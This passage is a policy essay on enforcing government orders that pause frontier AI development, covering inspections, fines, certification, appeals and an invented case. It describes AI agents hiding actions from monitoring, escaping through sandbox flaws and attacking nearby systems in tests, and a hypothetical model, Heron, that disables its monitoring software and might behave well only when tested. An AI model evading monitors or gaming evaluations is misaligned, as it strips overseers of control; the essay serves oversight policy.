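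Inspectors on site can question engineers and ask to see a job that looks odd, but they cannot tell what a rack of computers is calculating by looking at it, and a small team cannot be at every data centre. What they can check also depends heavily on the terms of their access. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI, and staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they used company devices, which never left the building. The researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The company says it has fixed the problems in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified that. Inspectors enforcing an order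 would need the right to return and test the repairs.

A sworn statement takes very little effort and makes a particular person responsible for its accuracy, but that person may be honestly mistaken. If OpenAI's incident managers had sworn on 6 July that they understood what the agents had been doing, the statement would have been false, although they might have believed it. Similarly, the NSA gave the surveillance court inaccurate reports because nobody at the agency understood the whole system. Signatories should therefore have to say which records they checked and what they do not know.

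Overseers can check the company's account against electricity and cloud records, which come from outside it. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so power use should fall when the run stops. But power use may hardly change if the company uses the freed chips to serve customers. Cloud bills show how much computing a company rented and where, which may reveal a site missing from its logs, but they usually show little about what the computing was for. Some cloud providers are not fully independent because they own shares in AI companies, as Amazon does in Anthropic.

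These checks work best for a large training run. A ban on using a model for research is the hardest to verify, because the work may need few chips and look like ordinary coding. Inspectors would have to read samples of what the model was asked to do.

### The price of disobeying

The AI Kill Switch Act's highest fine, $20 million a day, would have been about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue of roughly $178 million at the end of July 2026. In February, when the company's annual run rate was $14 billion, the fine would have been about 52% of daily revenue. A fixed fine can become a much weaker deterrent within six months in an industry that grows this fast.

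Even 11% overstates the pressure to comply, because an order that covers only internal research doesn't affect sales. The company would compare the fine with the value of staying ahead. Defying a 30-day order would cost $600 million, less than 1% of a year's revenue at that rate. Some executives would think that worth paying for a month's lead.

A fine that grows would be harder to plan for than a fixed one. In 2007 Yahoo refused to hand over foreigners' messages that the government demanded under a new surveillance law. The surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008, and the government asked for a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. Yahoo complied in May while it appealed. A fine that started at $20 million a day and doubled weekly would exceed $178 million a day in the fifth week.

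Personal liability would put pressure on the people who decide whether a company obeys an order to pause. Since 2002 the chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. A law on AI could require a company's head of research to certify every week that the company was obeying the order. That person would then have a strong reason to look for computing jobs left running and to refuse a request to restart early.

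Criminal liability can also extend beyond lying. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent. His fine was only $250, and prison would be hard to justify without such proof. Imprisoning AI managers on the same basis would also be unwise, because managers who feared punishment for every agent's mistake might discourage engineers from reporting mistakes. Criminal penalties are better suited to knowing defiance and false certificates, and a company that promptly reports its own violation should be treated leniently.

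### Expiry, restarting and secret appeals

When a federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for the same period. A 30-day limit would suit an AI order better, since most of the companies' pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks. But a company could then stall until the order expired. To prevent that, the law could exclude from the limit any days when the company had failed to hand over evidence that inspectors had requested.

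The order should also state what the company has to show before it restarts. The company should have to explain why the system behaved as it did, show that the behaviour has changed, and have a way to stop it if it returns. Repairing the flaw may not be enough. In July, OpenAI patched its server, and within days the agents were getting out through a different flaw. Anthropic found in the spring that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training tasks, which is a reason to have someone else confirm the company's explanation.

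Tests based on the last incident are necessary, but a new model may fail in a way that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI built simulations that tempted models to attack nearby systems during a hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of them, and Astra never did. These results are good evidence about that fault, but Anthropic has admitted that its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

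The restart in October shows why an outsider should set the standard for resuming training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's claim that its tests found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. An agency might reasonably want more than the absence of an easy route. It could not have publicly asked for more before the restart, because OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

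OpenAI has also adopted a useful rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if its monitoring system alerts them to a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule uncertainty would have been enough reason to pause it. A government order could make the rule binding while the company regained its permissions.

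A company must be able to appeal without revealing its secrets or describing a weakness that attackers could use. There is a precedent in Yahoo's case, which its lawyers argued against the government in the secret surveillance court and then before a secret appeals court. The appeals court ruled against Yahoo in August 2008 and published a censored opinion the following January, but the public did not learn the company's name until 2013. An AI law could keep the hearing closed and require the court to publish a summary within, say, six months. The order to pause should stay in force during the appeal, as the order against Yahoo did, and the judge should have a deadline to rule.

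### An invented case

In an imaginary case, a chatbot company called Alder uses an unreleased model, Heron, to write training code for its next model. Cleared inspectors work at Alder, and a new law lets the government issue 30-day halt orders.

On day 1 an inspector reads the past week's logs and sees that Heron switched off its monitoring software in 14 of 9,000 sessions. Alder's engineers had noticed a few of these sessions and blamed a software bug. The inspector reports the finding to the agency, which issues an order on day 2:

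- Alder must stop training the next model at its next checkpoint.
- Heron may not work on the next model or use the internet.
- Alder must keep all of Heron's checkpoints and logs, and may not move the weights.
- Ten safety researchers may run Heron on a sealed network while an inspector watches.
- Alder's customers may keep using its older models.

Alder's head of research certifies on day 3 that the company has complied. The logs are consistent with this, and power use at the main data centre has fallen. On day 5, however, a cloud provider's bill shows a job running at a rented site. A small team had been training a version of the next model through its own account without her knowledge. Alder stops the job within an hour. The agency could seek up to $60 million for the three days, but it accepts $2 million because the mistake was honest. It also requires Alder to provide a list of every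 cloud account.

On day 8, Alder appeals to a judge in a closed court, arguing that the next model had no part in the fault. The judge keeps the training run on hold because Heron wrote much of its code and nobody has checked that code for sabotage.

By day 20 Alder has found a likely cause. Some training tasks rewarded Heron for finishing quickly, and the monitoring software slowed it down. Alder removes those tasks and retrains Heron from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began. Meanwhile, engineers review the code for the next model and find no sabotage. On day 30 the judge extends the order but narrows it. Training of the next model can resume, but Heron still may not work on it.

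The inspectors then run the retrained Heron 20,000 times. At the old rate they would expect about 31 incidents, and they see none. This gives 95% confidence that the new rate is below about 1 in 6,700. With 9,000 sessions a week, even a rate just under that limit would mean about one incident a week. Because of this remaining risk, the agency lifts the order on day 45 only on condition that separate software, which Heron cannot change, ends any session in which Heron tries to disable monitoring. The inspectors also keep reading logs of Heron's ordinary work, in case it behaved well only because it recognised the test.
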